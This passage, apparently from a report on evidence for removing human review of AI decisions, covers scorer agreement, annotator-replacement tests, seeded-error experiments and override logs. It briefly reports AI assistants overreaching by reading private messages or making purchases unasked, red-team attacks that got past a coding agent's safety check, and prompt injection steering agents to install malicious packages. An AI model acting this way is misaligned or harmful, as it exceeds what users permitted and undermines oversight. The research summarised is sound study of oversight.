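| Random sample: exact agreement | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Random sample: weighted kappa | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Low-confidence answers: exact agreement | 78.9% | 72.5% |
| Low-confidence answers: weighted kappa | 0.69 | 0.61 |

On the random sample, the engine agreed with human scorers slightly more than they agreed with each other, but it agreed with them clearly less on the answers where its confidence was low. Since people scored those low-confidence answers, the most relevant figure is the engine's agreement with people on the remaining answers, which the two samples together imply is roughly 90%. This is good evidence for removing human scorers from the high-confidence answers and keeping them on the low-confidence ones.

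Essays were harder for the engine to score. On each of the two scales, it gave exactly the same score as people for 49% to 61% of essays and differed by more than one point for 7% to 13%. Its weighted kappa was still 0.81 to 0.92, well above 0.70, because most of the differences were only one point.

The agency applied the same thresholds separately to male and female students, Black, Latino and white students, economically disadvantaged students, and English learners. Every question passed for every group, except one two-point question for male students and one for English learners. These checks could detect an engine that agrees well with people on average but poorly for one group.

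The agency's statement that every question met its criteria depends on the sample. In a smaller set of answers that were not used to train the engine, one two-point question failed. The engine agreed with human scorers on 77.0% of answers, while two human scorers agreed with each other on 84.1%. That gap of 7.1 points exceeds the 5.25 the agency allows. The question passed on the full random sample, where the gap was 4.6 points, but that sample included some answers used to train the engine. The smaller set is also an imperfect test, because it consisted mainly of answers on which two human scorers had agreed, and those are probably easier to score.

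Fixed rules gave about 10% of essays an automatic zero, usually because the essays had fewer than nine words or mostly copied the question or reading passage. The state did not send these essays to human scorers, so they were not part of the comparison. The rules may well be right, but the random sample can't confirm this because the agency drew it from the remaining essays. A blind comparison that excludes some kinds of cases provides no evidence about removing human review from them.

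The evidence was much stronger for another narrow group, answers that the engine flagged as made up largely of words absent from its training data. Expert scorers scored 97% to 100% of these answers as zero. The agency is considering whether to stop sending them to people.

According to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, about one third of the scores went up after rescoring. This is weak evidence that the engine was generally too harsh. In spring 2024, two people gave the same mark on each part of an essay only 60% to 74% of the time, so a second human reading would also have changed many scores that people had given. The district requested the rescoring, so the tests were probably not a random sample. In the state's random sample, the engine's mean score was within 0.13 standard deviations of the human mean on every question, with no general tendency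 to mark lower. The Dallas result does show how much an individual student can gain from a second reading.

### The alternative annotator test

The essay-scoring criteria compare averages with fixed thresholds. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for the similar decision of whether a language model may replace the people who label data for research. The test needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 cases.

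1. Leave out one person. For each case, measure how well that person's label matches the labels of the others, and do the same for the model.
2. Count the cases in which the model matched the others better, those in which the person did, and the ties.
3. Test whether the person's net advantage is smaller than an allowance, ε, for the cost of using people. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
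4. Repeat this for each person. The winning rate is the share of people whom the model beats after a correction for running several tests. The model passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

Suppose three reviewers and an AI each approve or reject the same 100 applications without seeing one another's decisions. All three reviewers agree on 78 applications, and the AI gives a different answer on eight of those. On the other 22, one reviewer differs from the other two. The AI agrees with the majority on 19 of these, and in those 19 the dissenting reviewer is A 12 times, B five times and C twice.

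| Reviewer left out | AI matches the others better | Reviewer matches the others better | Tied | *p*-value with ε = 0.1 | *p*-value with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 | 80 | 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 87 | 0.028 | < 0.001 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 90 | 0.10 | < 0.001 |

The middle column is always eight because, with three reviewers and a yes/no decision, a reviewer can beat the AI only when all three reviewers agree and the AI differs. The test statistic is:

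**t = (reviewer's net advantage − ε) / standard error**

Reviewer C's net advantage is (8 − 2)/100, or 0.06. With ε at 0.1 and a standard error of 0.031, *t* is −1.28, which is too close to zero to count as a win for the AI. Reviewer B's *p*-value would be low enough in a single test, but correcting for three tests lowers the threshold to about 0.018. The AI therefore beats only reviewer A, so its winning rate is one third and it fails the test. With ε at 0.2, it beats all three reviewers and passes.

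So the same 100 decisions can justify replacing the reviewers or keeping them, depending on the value of ε that the organisation chooses. The results of Calderon and colleagues' experiments also depended on ε. When it was below 0.05, every model failed on all but one of the ten datasets. When it was above 0.3, nearly every model passed on nearly all of them. Calderon and colleagues advise researchers to justify their choice of ε, taking into account the cost of mistakes, and suggest a stricter pass mark where the stakes are high.

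An allowance of 0.2 for experts is hard to defend for a human checkpoint. It lets a model pass even if the expert matches the group better than the model does in up to 20 more cases per 100 than the reverse. The allowance is larger for experts because they are expensive and usually reliable, but their cost doesn't make an AI's mistakes less harmful to the people affected. An organisation should weigh that cost against the harm from errors, as in the formula for the value of the checkpoint, and examine the eight cases in which the AI contradicted all three reviewers. If those eight are fraudulent applications that the AI approved, passing the test is weak evidence that human review can be removed.

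The test also doesn't compare decisions with known correct answers. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the best possible model by their measure always gives the majority's answer, even when the majority is wrong. The test therefore suits tasks where human judgment defines the right answer, such as rating how helpful a reply is. It is less suitable for tasks such as deciding whether a payment is fraudulent.

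### Where language models diverge from human raters

Overall results can hide large differences between types of judgment. Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found at least one that passed on nine of the ten datasets with some form of prompt. On skin-lesion images, all the models tested passed on colour features, such as the number of colours present, but struggled with shape features, such as asymmetry and irregular borders. On ratings of emotional support for queer teenagers, where the human annotators were experts, every model passed on sensitivity, but every model failed on four of the ten aspects. The failures were often on aspects that require emotional intelligence or understanding context. Newer models may do better on all of these, but an organisation would still need to test each type of judgment separately.

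A model can also pass because nearly all the answers are the same. When experts rated whether summaries were consistent with their source texts, they gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral 7B, a small model, also gave mostly top scores and passed, while stronger models gave the top score only about 30% of the time and failed. Yet across all four aspects of summary quality, Mistral's scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.12. Its result resembles that of a reviewer who approves everything without reading. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare answers more weight in such cases.

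*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version of the test for teams in which each person sees only some of the cases. It repeatedly draws panels of human labels, replaces one label in each panel with the model's, and measures how Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, the model passes if the test can rule out a rise in disagreement of more than 10%. For a human panel with an alpha of 0.80, this allows the mixed panel's alpha to fall to 0.78. The allowance is smaller when people agree closely, whereas the original test's allowance is largest when the model would replace experts.

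Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35.3%). With the best of several prompts for each combination, the pass rate rose to 47.3%, although choosing a prompt after seeing its results gives a model extra chances to pass. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the dataset. In many of the passing combinations, the model increased agreement within the panel. But a model can pass overall and still disagree with a smaller group of annotators, so Omar and colleagues recommend a separate test for each group when its views matter.

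The 10% margin applies to the whole panel, in which most of the labels are still human. In a panel of three, the model is in two of the three pairwise comparisons, so it can disagree with people about 15% more often than they disagree with each other before the panel's disagreement rises by 10%. A pass is reasonable evidence for replacing one of several reviewers, but much weaker evidence for removing the only one, because nobody would be left to notice the model's errors.

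## Experiments that measure how many errors reviewers catch

Unlike a blind comparison, an approval log covers reviewers who have seen the AI's answer, but it gives only their override rate:

**Override rate = (e × c) + ((1 − e) × w)**

As in the formula for the value of the checkpoint, *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the catch rate and *w* is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides. An override rate of 2% could come from an AI that is wrong 2% of the time and a reviewer who catches every error, an AI that is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer who catches one error in five, or a reviewer who catches no errors and overrides only correct recommendations. A longer log gives a more precise estimate of the override rate but can't distinguish between these cases.

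An organisation can measure how many errors a reviewer catches by placing known errors among real cases. Each seeded error looks like any other recommendation, and the organisation records whether the reviewer overrides it. If a reviewer overrides 40 of 50 seeded errors, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. The organisation can then combine this rate with the override log to estimate how many real errors the reviewer missed. If the same reviewer corrected 40 real errors in that period, the AI probably made about 50, and the reviewer missed about ten.

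That estimate is accurate only if the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones. If half the seeds are obvious, the measured catch rate is 55%. But if nine in ten of the AI's real errors are subtle, the true catch rate is 27%. The best seeds are therefore the AI's own past mistakes, which the organisation can collect from random audits.

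Experimenters can measure wrong overrides in the same way, by giving reviewers answers known to be correct. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of three open-source projects decided whether to accept code patches. According to LeadDev, they saw 296 AI-generated patches, with known-good human patches mixed in. All the human patches had passed the automated tests, but the reviewers approved only 68% of them. Without this baseline, readers might have blamed the AI for every rejected AI patch.

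### Threat images in airport X-rays

Real bombs are so rare in passenger baggage that an airport can't judge its screeners by how many they find. To solve this problem, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe software that inserts artificial but realistic threat images into the X-rays during normal work. The software shows a message when the screener detects an inserted image, misses one by not responding in time, or raises an alarm on a bag where it inserted nothing. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues note that many airports use this method to measure detection performance.

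In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that some inserted images look artificial, which could undermine the method. A screener who recognises a fake by its blurred edge has not shown that they would recognise a real bomb. Seeded AI errors have the same weakness if, for example, they all carry the same timestamp.

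Rarity itself makes people miss things. A 2007 psychology paper cited in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* calls low target prevalence a "stubborn source of errors" in visual search. Signal detection theory suggests one reason. Suppose that every bag gives the screener an impression of danger, that these impressions follow a bell curve for harmless bags and another for dangerous ones, and that the averages of the two curves are two standard deviations apart. The screener raises the alarm above some threshold. The threshold that produces the fewest mistakes in total depends on how common threats are:

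| Share of bags with a threat | Threats caught | False alarms among harmless bags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 0.05% |

The screener is equally good at telling bags with threats from bags without them in all three rows. When threats are rare, the easiest way to make few mistakes is to hardly ever raise the alarm. That is a poor strategy if misses do much more harm than false alarms. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the screener in the bottom row should use the threshold from the top row.

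Seeding therefore affects the catch rate as well as measuring it. If one real case in 1,000 contains an error and the organisation adds a seeded error to one case in 50, reviewers meet errors about 21 times as often as before. They may become more alert, and their catch rate may fall again once the seeding ends. A one-week audit with many seeds could make a checkpoint look much better than it normally is.

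### Dangerous commands among permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a seeded-error test of people supervising an AI agent. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command. In auto mode, which the announcement made the default for most plans, an automated check blocks commands it classifies as risky and lets the rest run.

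Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

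The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked six that the check allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
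| Human approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

On these commands, replacing human approval with the check would have cut the number of misses from 910 to 116. Keeping both would have cut it to 110. The testers caught six (5%) of the 116 commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those that it blocked. If the testers and the check had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The two tended to miss the same commands, so human approval added even less protection than the testers' overall catch rate of 13.6% suggests.

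Testers also got worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is a natural explanation, but some of the decline could reflect which testers were left. Anthropic doesn't state whether the command's timing was random, and testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

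The developer ran this study on its own product and used it to justify a product decision. The largest gap in its account is the lack of a false-alarm rate for the experiment, so the 89% doesn't show how much harmless work the check would have interrupted. The study measures the catch rate but not the other terms of the value formula.

The test conditions could have raised or lowered the human catch rate. People with nothing of their own to lose may read prompts less carefully, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, which could have made them more likely to catch it. Even if working on their own projects had tripled their catch rate, it would have been only 41%, so the gap between human and machine is probably real for commands like these.

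This is much less certain for subtler dangers. Deleting a database may be a disaster or a routine clean-up, and the owner may know which it is even when the check doesn't detect the difference. An experiment that puts a single obvious danger in each session can't test this knowledge. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the automated check by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Anthropic had seen and a separate set it had not. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

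Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about coding agents, accepts that an automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. For example, he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from following plausible instructions to install a malicious package.

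### Independent tests of people supervising agents

The closest independent comparison found a much higher human catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

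Some of these actions were not mistakes from the user's point of view. In the group that had to approve each action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which most travellers would probably not mind. Without that action, the group's blocking rate rises to 68%. The study also used only 18 plain-language prompts, so it resembles the start of a coding session more than the end. Human catch rates clearly depend on the task, so neither 14% nor 60% is a safe assumption for a different checkpoint.

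Yan's second group saw only the actions that a language model had escalated. The model escalated all seven unrequested actions and three of the 11 necessary ones. Participants approved 46% of the unrequested actions. Automatically blocking every escalated action would have stopped all seven unrequested ones, but it would also have interrupted three necessary ones.

When an AI's work looks finished, reviewers can miss errors and remain confident. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automated checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not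 fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Time spent on a task was a better indicator than confidence of whether a participant had fixed the defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Some of the extra time went on the repair itself, so a minimum review time would not necessarily help. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

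Surveys suggest that inattention to permission prompts is common outside the laboratory. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than other developers, so warning people about the risks may not be enough. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) concludes from interviews and a survey that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference.

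### Automation bias among professionals

Experts are also vulnerable to automation bias. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Accuracy on cases with wrong suggestions is close to a catch rate, since the reader must reject the suggestion to be right. Even at 45% accuracy, radiologists misread more than half of these cases.

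A better AI can make reviewers less careful. The same paper cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. If an organisation measured its reviewers' catch rate with last year's model, that rate may therefore be higher than their catch rate with this year's.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant for a job or loan from each of 12 pairs. The researchers assigned 460 to decide alone, 474 to get advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality,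 and 477 to get advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. They told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were equally likely to follow either AI. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. Those with the fair AI showed no gender bias, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. Still, participants often went against the advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

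Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. Participants often rejected the advice for reasons mostly unrelated to its fairness, including their own preferences between groups. A log of this process would contain many overrides and look like active oversight, but the overrides would not stop the discrimination. The Commission's summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

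The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary errors. The generic AI predicted applicants' performance more accurately than the fair one, and participants earned more when they chose better performers, so following the generic AI could make financial sense even though it produced unfair results. Walter (2023) draws on research on oversight failures in general to recommend using human monitors only where they have proved effective for the case in question.

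### When human and AI together beat the better of the two

Individual experiments can support almost any view of human review, so an average across many is useful. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper compares results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

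On average, human-AI combinations did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when the human was stronger than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern:

| | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
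|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Participants could recognise many of the AI's errors in the bird task, but they were barely better than chance in the hotel task and so had little basis for choosing which advice to reject. If this explanation is correct, testing the reviewer and the AI separately can help an organisation predict how review will affect accuracy. A reviewer who is clearly weaker than the AI will probably make the final decisions less accurate than the AI's own.

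When deciding whether to remove human review, the most important comparison is between the human-AI combination and the AI alone, because the AI alone is what would remain. Many studies compare the combination only with a human working alone. In the hotel task, that comparison would make the human's contribution look like a success, even though removing the human would have raised accuracy from 69% to 73%.

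The averages don't settle any particular case, because results varied widely between experiments and many participants were students or online workers rather than trained reviewers. The experiments mostly measured accuracy or quality, not harm, so a reviewer who slightly lowers accuracy but prevents a few disasters would count as a failure. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also points out that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

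Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI combinations did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) but again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). The −0.35 estimate comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so extraction errors may have affected the estimates.

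### Changes that raise the catch rate

One remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. The log then also records disagreements they would have dropped after seeing it. Dissanayake and colleagues mention "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think about a problem before or while they receive help, as a response to over-reliance. But reviewers must then do the whole task themselves, which removes most of the time the AI saves.

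If reviewers decide before seeing the AI's answer, the process also needs a rule for settling disagreements. In the hotel task, people working alone were right 55% of the time, while the AI was right 73% of the time. If the reviewers' first answers always prevailed, the final decisions would be only 55% accurate. Sending disagreements to a more skilled person would still catch the extra errors without accepting every wrong override. The method therefore suits reviewers who are good at the task and decisions important enough to justify doing the work twice.

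Another remedy is to show reviewers fewer cases. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study suggests that long runs of prompts are harmful. Removing harmless cases also makes errors more common among those that remain. In the signal detection example, a filter that raises the share of errors from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 increases the reviewer's catch rate from 10% to 46%. But the reviewer never sees any errors that the filter removes, and the remaining cases may be harder to judge.

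In Yan's experiment, reducing the number of prompts did not by itself help people block more unrequested actions. The group that saw only escalated actions had 10 prompts instead of 18, and seven of the 10 were for unrequested actions. Yet it blocked 53.9% of those actions, compared with 59.6% in the group that was asked to approve every action. A third group wrote standing rules in advance, such as "always ask before spending money". It averaged 10.9 prompts but blocked only about 40%, mostly because people approved the actions when the assistant asked. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause fatigue, so fewer prompts could still help in a long shift.

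Feedback on seeded errors has more direct support. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed between two rounds of programming tasks. The share of silent defects participants fixed rose from 27.8% (10 of 36) to 51.4% (18 of 35). Every participant received the feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain. However, The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

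A warning may also work only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the automated checks had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples were small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Airport screeners get feedback throughout their work, which may suit this problem better than annual training.

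Dividing the work between a person and an AI may help more than asking the person to check all of it. In *AutoAnalysis*, human-AI combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies differed in other ways that could explain this. A bank could let the AI verify the figures in a loan application and ask a person to judge the explanation for a missed payment. The person would then have a decision to make, and the bank could measure the error rate for each part.

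## What override logs from working systems reveal

Most organisations already have an override log, so it is usually the first evidence people offer for removing a reviewer. A log that records only approvals and rejections can't show whether the AI is good or the reviewer is inattentive, because both produce few overrides. A log with more fields can rule out some explanations, but someone still has to check a sample of cases to find out whether the AI or the reviewer was right.

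### What a useful log records

AWS advises customers to log every oversight decision with the reviewer's identity, the reason and the time. Logging every decision matters because a log of only rejections doesn't show how many cases the reviewers saw. But interpreting the decisions requires several other fields.

| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The AI's advice and confidence score | Comparing agreement on confident and doubtful cases |
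| The AI's version | Separating the current system's record from those of earlier versions |
| Whether the reviewer saw the advice before deciding | Separating blind agreement from agreement that the advice may have influenced |
| The reviewer's first decision and final decision | Counting how often people change their minds after seeing the advice |
| Time spent | Finding approvals too quick for anyone to have read the case |
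| Reason | Grouping overrides by cause |
| Reviewer, by name or code | Comparing people who handle similar cases |
| Case type | Finding kinds of case on which the reviewers and the AI often differ |
| Later reversal | Finding errors that an appeal, complaint or audit exposed |

The version field can change the conclusion. Suppose a team has 3,000 reviews without an override, but it replaced the AI's model 200 reviews ago. Even if reviewers catch every error, the upper bound on the current model's error rate is about 1.5%, not 0.1%.

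Logged review time is most informative when it is very short. Nobody can read a ten-page file in four seconds, but a logged hour may only mean that the reviewer left the file open during lunch.

Later reversals are one of the few ways to find missed errors in a log, but they usually reveal only one kind, because people wrongly refused a benefit may appeal, while those wrongly granted one rarely complain. If one in ten wrongly refused applicants appeals successfully, five reversals imply about 50 wrong refusals but give no estimate of wrong approvals.

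### Reasons required only for disagreement

Some systems let a reviewer accept advice with one click but require an explanation for rejecting it. The explanations are useful, but writing them makes disagreeing more work. Suppose a caseworker doubts ten of 100 recommendations, and each explanation takes three minutes. Rejecting all ten adds half an hour. If the caseworker is busy and rejects only the four worst, the logged agreement rate is 96% instead of 90%, and the other six doubts are not recorded.

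Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that the UK Home Office uses for immigration enforcement. IPIC recommends actions for officials to consider. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about the tool through freedom of information requests. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that officials with heavy targets and backlogs will therefore be inclined to rubber-stamp the recommendations.

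The Home Office's reply appears in the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's information regulator. The Home Office says it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations. Accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger the action, because staff must still enter it in a separate casework system. The Home Office also uses a random sample to check its data and rules every year, and says the caseworker always makes the final decision.

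Privacy International and the Home Office also disagree about how much the tool influences. Privacy International points to training materials that mention bail conditions, deportations and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme. The Home Office says that IPIC only suggests which cases to prioritise and never whether to grant an application or bail. The ICO accepted that description, but it was deciding whether the department could withhold parts of the documents, not whether its reviews were effective. Privacy International took the wider dispute to the ICO in August 2025. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* alleges that human involvement is often limited and that "design nudges" encourage officials to accept recommendations.

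Having no targets removes one source of pressure to accept recommendations, but rejecting one still takes more work. The separate entry step gives officials a second chance to stop a mistake, but it adds little if the same person completes both steps without rechecking the case. The yearly sample would be better evidence if it included accepted recommendations and someone judged them without knowing the caseworker's decision.

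An organisation can remove most of the imbalance by asking reviewers for a short reason whether they accept or reject the AI's recommendation. If that takes too long, it can ask for reasons on all rejections and a random tenth of acceptances, as long as reviewers decide before learning which acceptances need one. Disagreeing would still take slightly more work, but the log would also include some reasons for agreeing.

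### How hospitals judge overrides of medication alerts

Hospitals have studied overrides for decades. When a doctor enters a prescription, software checks it against the patient's allergies, other medicines and test results, and may show a warning. The doctor overrides the warning by continuing anyway. Much of this software uses fixed rules rather than machine learning. The doctor also makes a decision before seeing any warning, whereas many reviewers of AI decisions see the machine's answer first.

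Doctors override most drug safety alerts. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found override rates of 49% to 96%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found rates of 46.2% to 96.2% in 23 studies. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* counted 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023, of which doctors and other staff overrode 98.9%.

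To find out whether overrides were appropriate, researchers usually write criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and earlier research. Pharmacists, doctors or nurses then read the patients' records and apply the criteria. For example, a doctor who overrides a dose alert may give the reason "will monitor as recommended", which the assessors accept if there is evidence that monitoring protects patients. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, assessors judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate overall. The share also varied by type of alert:

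| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63.4% to 100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Kidney function | 27% to 87.5% |
| Older patients | 14.3% to 57% |

The assessors agreed closely with each other (kappas of 0.79 to 0.97), which shows that people can apply a set of criteria consistently. But each study developed its own criteria, so some of the variation in the table may come from stricter or looser definitions of "appropriate".

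Two reviews of patient records show why the override rate alone can't establish whether prescribers or alerts are at fault. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined alerts about medicines that can be dangerous for people with weak kidneys. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of them, and only 85 of the 289 overrides researchers checked (29.4%) were appropriate. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, the alerts were at fault. Researchers checked 382 alerts for 20 medicines whose alerts doctors often overrode, and only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant.

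The second review is unusual because it also checked 182 alerts that doctors had not overridden. Only 28 alerts in the whole sample were relevant, so at least 154 of those 182 (about 85%) were irrelevant. An organisation that treated every accepted alert as correct would have been wrong about all the irrelevant ones.

The reasons that doctors enter can also be poor evidence. AHRQ PSNet's *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2019), a US government summary of research at ten clinical sites, reports 177 distinct reasons. The underlying study found that some had nothing to do with drug interactions. In many, the doctor promised a future step, such as lowering a dose or ordering a test. In others, the doctor left the matter to a colleague, who often couldn't see the note. A log that contains "will monitor" should therefore be linked to the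 patient's later test results to check whether the monitoring took place.

### Retiring alerts that staff almost always override

Hospitals also use override logs to decide whether to remove the machine's advice rather than the human review. If doctors override an alert nearly every time, the hospital considers removing it and leaving the decision to them.

In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. They left out warnings about allergies and drug interactions. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. A panel of more than 30 experts then discussed why the hospital needed each alert and why staff overrode it.

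Eight of the 11 alerts had stable override rates, which the panel traced to poor design in three cases, regulatory requirements in four and overlapping work in one. Staff took no action on 99% of reminders to verify a patient's existing medicines, because the reminder appeared when a doctor opened the medicines list before the pharmacist had finished with it. They also took no action on 98% of 141,431 alerts about suicidal thoughts. Diagnoses such as depression in the patient's long-term record triggered this alert, even if the patient was in hospital for something else. Retiring every alert with a 98% override rate would have removed it, although correcting the trigger could keep the warning for patients who need it.

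Hospitals often narrow an alert before they retire it. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* used records of staff responses at Vanderbilt University Medical Center to generate changes to alert rules. The changes that experts approved could have prevented 9.3% of alerts, even though the hospital already held monthly meetings to review alerts with low acceptance. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* recommended turning off four alerts and refining others, and estimated that this would eliminate 32% of irrelevant alerts.

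Staff opinion isn't enough to decide which alerts to turn off. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, asked doctors and pharmacists which common alerts their hospital could safely remove, and concluded that several of the respondents' reasons were questionable on safety grounds. They suggested studying alternatives, such as alerts that depend on the doctor's specialty. A specialist may already know about an interaction that a new colleague on another ward still needs to be warned about.

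A record that justifies turning off an alert can be much too weak to justify removing a human reviewer. A trained doctor still makes the decision after a hospital turns off an alert, whereas removing a reviewer may let the AI's decision take effect without anyone looking at it.

### Overrides of credit scores

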